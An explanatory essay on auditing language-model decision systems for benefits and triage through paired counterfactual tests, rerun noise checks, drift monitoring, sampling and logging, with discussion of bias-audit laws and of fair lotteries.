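Kusner and colleagues formally defined the idea in 2017 and called it counterfactual fairness. Under their definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. This is hard to apply strictly, because a woman who had been born a man might have had a different job and medical history. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, therefore asks a narrower question that an auditor can answer, whether the system's own use of the attribute changed the decision.

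### Building the pairs

To test whether a claimant's gender affects the verdict, the office can take a random sample of real claims and copy each one, changing the claimant's name, title and pronouns throughout. If the doctor's letter in the copy still uses "she", a different verdict may be due to the contradiction rather than the gender.

The office has to leave out claims where gender is relevant, such as those involving complications of pregnancy. It can't test age this way at all if its rules treat older claimants differently.

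The office then runs both versions through the live system, with a marker that stops it from sending letters or payments. They need different claim numbers, or the software may reject the second as a duplicate. Some claims will go to a caseworker because the model gives different verdicts across runs. If changing the name moves a claim into or out of the caseworker's queue, the office should count this as a flip too, because the claimant may wait longer for a decision.

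The office also resubmits both versions unchanged to measure how many verdicts change on a rerun alone. Finally, it counts how often the woman loses where the man wins and how often the reverse happens.

### An audit of emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, applied this method to emergency triage. They took 9,368 records from a Boston hospital's emergency department and added invented first names that matched each patient's recorded gender and race. They then made a second version of each record with the name and gender changed, except in 22 that involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate trouble. Five models rated the patient's urgency in both versions from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), using four sets of instructions at temperature zero, for a total of 374,275 ratings.

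A flip against women means that the model rated the woman's version as less urgent than the man's. With the standard instructions, the results were:

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | Flip rate without name, age and gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
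| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

DeepSeek and Gemini clearly undertriaged women. DeepSeek rated the woman's version as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man's in about 3.8%, a net difference of 4.4 percentage points. Gemini's net difference was about 1.7 points. Young and Matthews cite an earlier study of emergency admissions in Bordeaux that found a gap of about 2.1%.

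The bias was much stronger for some patients. Among those with chest pain, 91 of DeepSeek's flips went against women and 10 against men. Gemini showed no bias against women under 45, but for patients aged 65 and over, its flips went against women 2.13 times as often as against men.

Comparing group averages would have missed DeepSeek's bias. The share of patients it rated as highly urgent differed by only 2.4 percentage points between women and men. Among patients with the same rating, the hospital had admitted nearly equal shares of women and men. Both gaps were within the limits that Young and Matthews had set in advance.

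These rates would not carry over directly to a real emergency department. Young and Matthews balanced the sample across urgency levels and complaints, and the short written summaries left out things a nurse would see, such as whether the patient could walk. The flips also don't show which of the two ratings was right.

### How much of this was noise

Removing the name, age and gender cut Gemini's flips from 11.7% to 0.5%. Young and Matthews compare this with a control in which Gemini rated the same 499 cases twice and changed two ratings, or 0.4%. But masking makes both versions of a pair identical, as in Hoffstedde and colleagues' test with Japanese CVs, so the last column of the table measures only how often ratings change when the same case is rated twice.

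That column provides a control for the other models, which Young and Matthews did not rerun separately. Gemini almost never changed its rating of identical text, so the name and gender must have caused nearly all of its flips. For GPT-4.1 Nano, they may have caused about half. The remaining three changed their ratings of identical text about as often as when the gender changed, or more often. The comparison is rough because removing the patient's age may have made the ratings less stable. Still, the flip rates for these three models don't support Young and Matthews's conclusion that all five responded to gender more than chance would explain. The best evidence that DeepSeek responded to gender is that its flips tended to favour men, which rerunning identical text should not cause.

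Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the flip rate in four of the five. DeepSeek's rose from 12.0% to 57.5%, and GPT-4.1 Nano's from 9.9% to 46.9%. Gemini's hardly changed, but only because it gave 93% of patients the most urgent rating, which left little room for flips. Telling the models to ignore demographic details also raised Mistral's flip rate, from 12.7% to 34.3%, and GPT-4.1 Nano's, to 38.1%. Young and Matthews interpret these increases as greater sensitivity to gender, but they did not rerun identical cases with those instructions. I suspect that many extra flips were noise, because Yorke found that verdicts changed more between reruns when the model reasoned first.

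A further test shows why both versions have to go through the same system. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender, 19.2% of Gemini's ratings flipped, and when they changed only the name, 18.5% did. Changing both together flipped only 11.7%. The single changes may have flipped more ratings because the new ratings came through a different hosting service from the original ones. That explanation is simpler than supposing that a name that matches the gender makes the model more stable. A benefits office could make the same mistake by comparing verdicts from its live system with verdicts from a test server.

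### Testing whether the flips lean one way

Suppose the benefits office tests 1,000 pairs and the verdict flips in 60. In 38 of those pairs, the model refuses the woman's claim and grants the man's identical one. In the other 22, it does the reverse. The office can use McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, to check whether chance could easily explain this split.

The test ignores the 940 pairs that didn't flip. If gender made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Sixty tosses give 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √60/2, or 3.87. The 38 flips against women are eight more than expected, or 2.07 standard deviations, and squaring this gives 4.27. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the general formula is:

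χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (38 − 22)² / 60 = 4.27

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so by the usual standard the office has found a bias against women. But the evidence is borderline. A common correction for small samples subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 3.75, just below the cutoff. The office should decide whether to apply the correction before it sees the results.

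The model grants claims under women's names 1.6 percentage points less often, so if half of the 10,000 monthly claimants are women, about 80 fewer of them get the benefit each month than if they had applied as men. An audit of 1,000 pairs would detect this difference only about half the time. The office would need about 1,800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Flips in both directions

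If the 60 flips had split evenly, the model would treat men and women equally on average, but the office would still have to find out why the verdicts changed. If two runs on the same input disagree 4% of the time, the office should expect about 40 of the 60 flips even if nobody had changed the gender.

The other 20 could come from a model whose verdicts change with almost any edit. The office can check this by replacing one woman's name with another woman's. If that flips as many verdicts as changing the gender does, gender is probably not the cause. Alternatively, opposite biases may be cancelling out, with the model harsher on women who report chronic pain and on men who report anxiety. To find out, the office has to count the flips separately for each type of claim, which takes a larger sample.

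A flip rate close to the rerun rate doesn't rule out a gender effect, because a moderate effect adds little to the flip rate. The direction of the flips is more informative. Suppose the model grants a borderline claim on 60% of runs under a man's name and 40% under a woman's. If it decides each version once, the man wins and the woman loses 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the reverse happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Flips then go against the woman 2.25 times as often as against the man, which is close to DeepSeek's pattern.

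The cause of a flip also affects what a refused claimant can complain about. If rerunning her claim unchanged would have reversed the verdict as often as changing her name to a man's, she lost through bad luck. If the model regularly grants her claim under a man's name, she lost because she is a woman, even if the model treats some men equally badly.

### Finding the people affected

Barach uses paired inputs to find individual decisions that the office should review. His method scores each candidate twice, the second time with details such as sex, race and age set to those of the favoured group. If the outcome changes, the method flags the decision and lists the attributes that contributed most.

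He tested it on simple statistical models he had trained himself, not on real hiring software. One model used census records and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as passing a job screening. The second scoring changed 8.0% of its decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances, so most of the changes went the other way. This is odd, because giving people the favoured attributes should rarely lower their scores.

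Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of the wrongly rejected candidates, compared with 6% if reviewers chose people by their group. The comparison overstates the benefit of ranking decisions by score change. He counts a candidate as wrongly rejected if the second scoring turns the rejection into an acceptance, so an office that had run the second scoring would already have a complete list of these candidates.

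Barach's models always give the same input the same score, so a single flip proves that the attributes changed the decision, but a single flip from a language model might be noise. The benefits office would therefore have to rerun both versions of each flagged claim. If the model grants the claim in nine of ten runs under a man's name and three of ten under a woman's, that is good evidence that the name affected the verdict, although a few such gaps will appear by chance if the office tests thousands of claims. A caseworker should then decide the claim without seeing the model's verdicts.

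Correcting the flagged decisions did not make the results equal. In the census data, the model's acceptance rate for women was originally 7.8% of its rate for men. The corrections raised this to 44.9%, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to proxies, details such as education and working hours that differ on average between men and women.

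### What else a pair can change

A name can suggest age, social class and religion as well as gender or race. If the office replaced every "Emily" with "Lakisha", it couldn't tell which of these had affected the model's output. Using many names for each group helps, because the other associations partly average out. Young and Matthews used 20 first names for each combination of gender and race. The office could instead change only the stated gender, but the model may treat "Keisha, 59-year-old male" as a mistake.

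Small differences in spelling can also affect a test. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models read passages about two named people and decide which of them, if either, the passage linked to a trait such as lacking stamina. They then added typos to about 30% of the words and asked again:

| Model | Changed from "neither" to naming someone | Changed from naming someone to "neither" |
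| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Ryu and colleagues call the first kind of change fabricated bias, although they did not check whether the model's new choice matched a stereotype. The difference between 30 and 24 for GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance, but typos alone produced a very large imbalance for Llama.

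The experiment tested models that look for bias in text, not models that decide claims. It is most relevant if the office uses a model to search claimants' letters or caseworkers' notes for prejudice, because a weak model may report more prejudice in badly typed text. The experiment also suggests a risk in making pairs by hand. If a clerk retypes the woman's letter under a man's name and corrects the spelling, the flips may all go in the same direction even if the model ignores gender. Software should therefore make the copies and preserve every typo.

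Paired inputs also can't detect proxies that the auditor leaves unchanged. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, removed names and contact details from about 10,000 real applications before nine language models scored them. The models still scored some racial groups above the median much more often than others. For GPT-4o, the lowest group's rate was 77% of the highest group's, and for o3-mini it was 64%. Eightfold's own product did best, at 96%, a result the company had an interest in finding. The CVs were not identical, so some of these gaps may reflect real differences in applicants' experience. But if the models were reacting to where people had studied or worked, swapping the names would not have revealed it.

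The benefits office's paired test can miss the same kind of error in chronic pain claims. If the model wrongly refuses nearly all such claims, it will refuse both versions of each pair and no verdict will flip. Yet if most people with chronic pain are women, the model will wrongly refuse more women than men. The office should therefore also compare grant rates between groups and have caseworkers check the refusals behind any large gap.

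Artificial test cases can also give misleading results, because the system may respond differently to a tidy one-page summary than to a 40-page file with scanned letters and missing dates. Copying real files avoids most of this problem, but the office should still have someone read a sample of the copies to see whether they can spot the altered ones.

### Bias-audit laws

New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias every year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the method in *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). The auditor calculates the share of applicants selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of Hispanic women and 50% of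 the group with the highest rate, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8.

The rules require data from the tool's past use, not paired inputs. They allow test data only when there is too little past data, so an employer with enough records could not substitute a paired-input audit. They also set no minimum ratio and require employers only to publish the results. Barach argues that laws like this one demand evidence about individual decisions, but New York's calculation covers only groups. If a tool's flips favored men as often as women, its ratio could be exactly 1 even though gender had decided the outcome for many applicants.

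Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

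Colorado's 2024 AI law included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect, and dropped the duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), covers decisions about jobs and public benefits, among others, and exempts most healthcare providers' medical decisions. It requires organisations to tell people when AI materially influences a decision about them and to explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable result. People can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law does not require bias audits, though organisations remain liable under the state's existing discrimination laws. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado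 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

Once its postponed rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require providers of recruitment and benefits systems to check their training and testing data for bias, but it does not require them to test with paired inputs.

The benefits office would therefore have to write a paired-input audit into its contract with the supplier. The contract should state which attributes the office will test, how many pairs it will use, how it will measure rerun disagreement and how large a bias it will accept. It should also let the office repeat the audit whenever the model changes. Colorado's law would help, because it requires developers to tell their customers about updates likely to affect a system's results.

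## Sampling past decisions and checking for drift

The benefits office can require the supplier by contract to announce every change to the model, but some changes may go unannounced, and the claims also change over time. To notice either kind of change, the office has to keep checking its past decisions. It does this with an audit sample, a set of past decisions that it selects by a stated rule and decides again.

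### Drawing the sample

The office could pick 500 of the month's 10,000 claims at random. The share of wrong verdicts in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole month. If 10% of all verdicts are wrong, the estimate will usually fall between about 7% and 13%.

A sample like this will include only about 25 of the month's 500 chronic-pain claims. The office could instead pick 200 chronic-pain claims and 300 of the 9,500 others, but then it has to correct for the imbalance. Suppose reviewers find 120 wrong verdicts among the 200 and 22 among the 300. The raw error rate is 142 in 500, or 28%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many chronic-pain claims. To correct it, the office multiplies each group's errors by the number of claims that each sampled claim represents:

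estimated errors = 120 × (500/200) + 22 × (9,500/300) = 300 + 697 = 997

That is 10% of the month's claims. The extra sampling cuts the margin of error for chronic pain from about 19 percentage points to 7, and raises the margin for the overall rate only from 2.6 points to 2.8. The office can also oversample refusals that might lead to someone losing their home. But every claim needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for claims that the office could never have picked.

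Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample of decisions. Nobody appeals against a wrong grant, and whether people appeal a refusal depends on their health, the advice they get and how convincing the refusal letter is. Suppose an update doubles the number of wrong refusals from 300 to 600 a month, but better-written letters cut the share of wrongly refused people who appeal from 20% to 8%. Even if every appeal succeeds, the number of successful appeals falls from 60 to 48, so the model seems to have improved.

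Complaints are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that users began reporting worse answers from Claude models in early August 2025, but that the company couldn't at first tell these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August. Still, the complaints pointed to a real problem that the company's own tests had missed. The office should therefore read appeals and complaints to find new kinds of error, and use the random sample to count errors.

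### Rerunning claims and deciding them afresh

Having the model decide 500 past claims again costs about $50, but it measures only stability. Measuring accuracy requires caseworkers to decide the claims afresh, without seeing the model's verdict or the decision letter. At $40 a claim, 500 reviews would cost $20,000, so the office might review 100 a month and combine several months' results. Caseworkers disagree with each other on 20% of claims, so one caseworker's disagreement with the model doesn't prove that the model made an error. A second caseworker should decide any disputed claim, also blind, with a third if needed.

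The two checks together can distinguish bad luck from a consistent fault:

| | Caseworkers agree with the original verdict | Caseworkers reach the opposite verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rerun gives the same verdict | No sign of a problem | Probably a consistent error |
| The rerun gives a different verdict | The claimant was lucky to get the right verdict | The claimant was unlucky |

### A rise from 4% to 7%

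Suppose the office still decides each claim with a single run and reruns 500 random claims each month. For a year, about 4% of the verdicts have changed, or 20 a month. This month 35 change, which is 7%. If the true rate were still 4%, the standard error, which measures how much the monthly figure typically varies by chance, would be:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.0088, or about 0.9 percentage points

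The three-point rise is more than three standard errors. Chance alone would produce 35 or more changed verdicts in only about one month in a thousand, so the rise probably has another cause. About 300 more claimants a month would now get the opposite verdict if their cases were run again.

This calculation treats the 4% as exact, which is reasonable after a year of reruns. If the 4% came from one earlier month of 500 claims, it would be uncertain too. The standard error of the difference would then be 1.4 points, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25.

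A sample of 500 will often miss smaller changes. A rise from 4% to 5% would affect 100 more people a month but is only about one standard error. The office would need about 3,200 reruns, costing $320, for an 80% chance of detecting it. If referrals and clearer rules later bring the share of final verdicts that change down to the 0.2% limit, 500 reruns will find about one change a month, and the rate could double without anyone noticing. The office should therefore also keep comparing single runs of the model.

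If the office reruns January's claims in December, it should run each claim twice to separate changes in the system from noise. Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, gave three chatbots the same 12 cases 11 months apart. ChatGPT changed its answer on four, Copilot on five and Gemini on seven. Some of these changes may have been noise, because the paper reports no same-day reruns and lists two model versions for Gemini but one each for ChatGPT and Copilot.

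### A fixed set of test claims

To find the cause of the rise, the office needs a fixed set of past claims with known correct verdicts, which it reruns whenever anyone changes the model, the prompt or the application form. If disagreement rises among new claims but not in the fixed set, the claims have probably changed, perhaps because more claimants now write their letters with chatbots. If it rises in both, the system has probably changed. Staff have to copy the old claims onto a new form before they can test it.

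*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift as the share of test cases on which two successive versions give different outcomes. Someone should review each difference, because the new version may have corrected a mistake rather than made one. As with rewording, the office should compare this share with how often each version gives a different outcome when the same case is run again.

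Overall accuracy is not enough, because an update can correct some verdicts and spoil others. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several models grade how relevant passages were to search queries, always with the same prompts. They counted the grades that the older version got right and the newer one got wrong, as a share of all items:

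| Update | Right grades that became wrong |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |

The Flash Lite update improved overall accuracy on both datasets that Yu and colleagues used. After a similar update, the benefits office's model could make fewer mistakes in total but still wrongly decide 570 claims a month that the old version would have got right. Some of the smaller losses may be noise, because Yu and colleagues reran only the Gemini Flash models and reported only that overall accuracy barely changed.

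A rubric did not reliably help. It cut the loss from the GPT update to 11.5%, but raised the loss from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash from 4.8% to 11.5%. The office also cannot easily predict which claims a model will start getting wrong after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no warning sign in how models answer worked everywhere.

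Changes to the prompt need the same test. When Commey added general rules to a small model's prompt, the number of answers that met the citation requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Commey suggests a test set of 50 to 200 cases, which is small enough to run after every change. A set of that size can detect a drop this large, but not a small rise in errors.

The set should include borderline claims, because small changes in a model are most likely to alter its verdicts on them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used the same principle, finding short inputs for which a model's two most likely next tokens were almost tied. They monitored 53 commercial services with these inputs and detected lasting changes in eight of them within 23 days. One provider's public log confirmed that it had started sending requests for one model to an entirely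 different one. The office also needs ordinary claims in the set, since a model can change its verdicts on borderline claims without becoming less accurate.

### Changes behind the same name

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether a fairness audit still described the same model a year later. Models decided whether and how much to invest in startups that differed only in the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the same dated version of GPT-4.1 5,400 times in September 2025 and another 5,400 times in September 2026. The overall pattern of bias changed by more than chance would easily explain. For example, the first audit found that founders with French names got more money than those with white American names, but the second found no difference. The evidence for a change in any single bias was weaker. The model also invested every time in both years, so only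 the amounts changed.

Replacing a model had a larger effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded 59% of the pitches in 2025, and its successor funded 74% of the same pitches in 2026. Among funded founders, the advantage of having attended an elite university fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. But the gap between elite graduates and other founders in the chance of getting any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

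An office can't rely on its provider to announce such changes. Facchini found no contract that promised a stable model. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. Google disclosed this in its public change log, but the model's responses didn't show it.

Unannounced changes are more frequent at some providers than others. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them, but none on the 19 OpenAI services. Their test can detect shifts too small to affect most verdicts.

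Even an unchanged model can start giving worse answers. In 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server during the worst hour. The office should run its fixed set every week as well as after known changes, through the same connection it uses to decide live claims.

### How US food assistance checks its decisions

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor American households buy food, has long had a system for checking decisions. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those again, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*. Reviewers interview the household and verify its circumstances from other sources, so they can find errors that rereading the file would miss. States also sample households whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended, according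 to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Report FY 2022*.

A state must adopt a plan to reduce errors if its payment error rate reaches 6%, or if it completes less than 98% of its required reviews. The second condition makes it harder for states to skip awkward cases. *Payment Error Rates*, by APHSA, an association of state welfare agencies, reports that the national rate rose from 7.36% in fiscal year 2019 to 11.54% in 2022. Congress had suspended the reviews, so no figures exist for the two years in between.

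In this programme, states review their own decisions and can face financial penalties for high error rates, so they have a reason to overlook mistakes. According to a USDA (2018) fact sheet, the department found data quality problems in 2014 and suspended error rates for fiscal 2015 and 2016 while it examined every state's system. To avoid this, the benefits office should have someone outside it recheck part of the sample, and should not punish staff for finding errors.

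The samples are also small, and the results arrive slowly. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* puts the average sample at 1,000 cases per state per year and reports that states may learn of a problem too late to act.

The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, and a separate rate covers denials and terminations. In the benefits office, wrong refusals are the most harmful errors, so they should be enough on their own to trigger action.

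### What to log

For each claim, the office should keep:

- the file exactly as the model received it, including the order of the documents
- the full prompt and settings
- the model it requested, and the model that the provider reports as having answered
- the date, and the verdict and reasons from every run
- the final decision and the official responsible for it

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording much of this for any model used as a judge, along with a plan for maintaining or retiring the system. In Facchini's case, saved copies of the 2025 prompts proved that the prompt hadn't changed, but nobody had recorded which model the provider reported as answering, so Facchini couldn't establish what had changed.

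The office also may not be able to rerun an old claim on the model that decided it. Only one of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025 was still available in the same way a year later. If the office wants to be able to check later whether a verdict was close, it has to run the claim several times when making the original decision. The records of these runs contain medical details, so the office should restrict who can read them and delete them once nobody can challenge the decision.

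### When to pause

Before it sees any results, the office should decide what will trigger a pause. If it reruns 500 cases a month and 4% of verdicts normally change, it could investigate at 29 changed verdicts and pause the system at 34. Chance alone would produce 29 or more about once in two and a half years, and 34 or more less than once in 30 years. This month's count of 35 would therefore trigger a pause.

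During a pause, the office can't give every claim to caseworkers, because 10,000 one-hour reviews a month would take more than 60 full-time staff. If the provider still offers the previous version, the office can return to it after checking it on the fixed set. Otherwise, it can run each new claim ten times, issue a verdict only when at least nine runs agree, and send the rest to caseworkers. If the 7% comes from claims whose verdicts are effectively coin tosses, there are now about 1,400 of them a month, and reviewing them would take about nine caseworkers.

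If blind reviews show that the model wrongly refuses many chronic-pain claims, the office should stop issuing those refusals, even if every run agrees.

### Reopening past decisions

About half of the 35 changed verdicts will be refusals that became grants. A caseworker should decide each of these claims afresh and, if it is valid, pay the benefit from the date it should have started. A grant on the rerun doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong or justify payment by itself, because it is as much a product of chance as the refusal was.

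If the model denies a previously granted claim when rerun, the office should keep paying unless a caseworker finds the person ineligible. SNAP rules require states to recover overpayments, but a claimant who gave accurate information shouldn't have to repay money because the office used an unstable model.

Reopening only the sampled claims would be unfair. If the model was equally likely to approve or refuse 1,400 of the month's claims, it refused about 700 of them, and a single rerun would reverse only about half of those refusals. The office should therefore rerun every refusal since its last normal drift check ten times and give caseworkers any that get mixed verdicts. For a month with 5,000 refusals, the reruns would cost $5,000 and the reviews about $28,000. An office that checked for drift only once a year might have to rerun 60,000 refusals.

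When the office has evidence that chance decided a refusal, it should write to the claimant instead of waiting for an appeal. Decisions have to become final at some point so that the office and claimants can plan around them. That is a good reason not to reopen every old claim after each update, but a weaker reason to leave these refusals alone.

A hospital can't wait for a monthly sample to correct individual triage decisions. If a rerun rates a patient as urgent after they have gone home, the hospital should phone them immediately.

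## When to keep or add randomness on purpose

The benefits office has tried to remove chance from its verdicts because the law entitles everyone who meets the test to the benefit. But suppose the office also runs a retraining course with 20 places and gets 60 applications. A language model ranks the applicants several times, with the files in a different order each time. Twelve applicants rank above the rest in every run. Another 16 swap places from run to run, and the other 32 always rank below them. The office could draw lots among the 16 for the remaining eight places.

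### Accidental and declared chance

If the office ran the model once and took the top 20, chance would still decide which of the 16 got in, but nobody would know the odds or be able to check the draw. In a declared lottery, the office announces the rule and the odds beforehand and records the draw. Ganesh and colleagues similarly use "randomness" for variation that someone controls on purpose and "arbitrariness" for variation that no one controls.

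*Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann, 2022) lists three conditions for using a lottery: nobody can sensibly divide the good, there are more claims than units, and respecting those claims matters more than any other aim, such as producing the most benefit. Disability benefits fail the second condition, but the course meets all three if the 16 would gain about equally from it.

Spiekermann adds that, besides giving equal odds, the office should be able to tell each loser truthfully that they could easily have won. A coin toss allows this, since a slightly different throw would have reversed the result. He contrasts it with reusing the lottery numbers that once assigned Dutch students to universities, where a loser with a better number would have studied in another city and might have become quite a different person.

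Deciding by old claim numbers would raise a milder version of this problem, because the losers would have hoped in vain from the day they applied. A clerk could also look up the numbers and choose a rule that favoured a friend.

### Equal claims and uncertain scores

The philosopher John Broome asked when fairness requires random selection in *Selecting people randomly* (1984). His argument, as he later developed it, runs roughly as follows:

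1. People have a claim to a good when fairness gives a reason to provide it to them, such as need or merit.
2. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.
3. When people with equal claims compete for too few indivisible goods, some of them must go without.
4. An equal chance is the best substitute that all of them can have.
5. The fair procedure is therefore a lottery with equal chances.

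The fourth premise is open to doubt, because a chance of a training place doesn't teach anyone a trade. But a lottery also prevents favouritism, which is a good reason to use one to break ties even if chances have no value in themselves.

Fairness can't be the office's only aim, either. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that fairness is perfect if all candidates get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Leaving the eight places empty would be fair to the 16 in this sense, but it would help nobody.

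Broome extends his theory to unequal claims by proposing a lottery weighted by their strength, because he thinks it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance. Other philosophers would use lotteries only to break exact ties. Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a very unfair result when a very weak claim wins.

Suppose that two patients need the same kidney and that each patient's chance of getting it is proportional to their chance of surviving with it. Over 100 such pairs:

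| The two patients' chances of survival | Survivors if the stronger claim always wins | Survivors with a weighted lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% and 49% | 51 | 50 |
| 75% and 25% | 75 | 62.5 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 | 98 |

The lottery leads to about one extra death in both the first row and the last. Hooker's objection is therefore about the one patient in 100 who loses a nearly certain recovery to someone with almost no hope. The middle row gives a different reason to reject full weighting, since the lottery leads to many more extra deaths when claims are moderately unequal.

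Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, respond to Hooker by proposing a partial lottery. People with the strongest claims receive the resource outright, and only those near the cut-off enter the draw.

Broome's argument has also been extended to scores from machine learning. A score only estimates the strength of a person's claim, and the estimate is less reliable for people who resemble few of the past cases the model learned from. An agency that always picks the people with the top scores treats doubtful differences as real, and the people the model underrates may lose every time. Fairness therefore requires giving a chance to people whose scores leave real doubt about who has the stronger claim.

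One study used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland to measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing some people at random. It assumed that an agency could help a quarter of them and wanted to reach those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Picking the quarter with the highest scores was right about 63.3% of the time. Giving half the places to the highest scorers and drawing lots for the rest among people near the cut-off lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

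They then trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's chance was proportional to the number of models that put them there. With one common type of model, this lottery awarded 32% of the places and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while a lottery of the same size among people near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6 points. Disagreement between the models was therefore a better guide to whom to include in the draw than closeness to the cut-off. A lottery can lower accuracy only slightly, but the claim that it is fairer still depends on Broome's argument.

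### One algorithm at every employer

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) starts from the premise that an employer who rejects someone for a silly reason does not wrong them just because the reason is silly. Discrimination and broken promises are wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness. A merely arbitrary rule serves the employer's own aims badly, but employers have no duty to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently.

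Creel and Hellman also argue that if many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, one mistake can shut a person out of much of working life. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. They would therefore make employers' decisions less uniform instead of trying to find and remove every arbitrary rule.

Creel and Hellman limit the first premise to fields without specific criteria for decisions, so it doesn't apply to the benefits office. The law specifies whom the office must pay and requires it to treat like cases alike. If the office refuses a qualified claimant by chance, it wrongs them even if it does so only once.

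Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One model picks nine of the ten and misses Juan, while an equally accurate model misses only Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random between such models for each decision. Juan would then have an even chance at each employer, and five employers would all reject him only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The draws have to be separate, because if the supplier drew once and sent the same result to all five employers, Juan would still have a 50% chance of rejection everywhere.

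A shared algorithm can also make hiring worse overall, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose each firm needs one analyst, and there are three applicants: Mina, who is outstanding, and two others who are equally ordinary. Each firm's own reviewer ranks Mina first half the time and last half the time. A commercial algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and last 30% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

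| | The other firm uses its own reviewer | The other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm uses its own reviewer | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each hires Mina 35% of the time, compared with 37.5% if both keep their own reviewers. The algorithm misjudges Mina 30% of the time, and both firms then pass her over. Two independent reviewers both misjudge her only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), because the second firm assesses her afresh.

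The effect depends on the kind of mistake. If the algorithm's mistakes put Mina second instead of last, the second firm would hire her anyway. Kleinberg and Raghavan find the loss under several standard models of ranking errors, but not all. Under one model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

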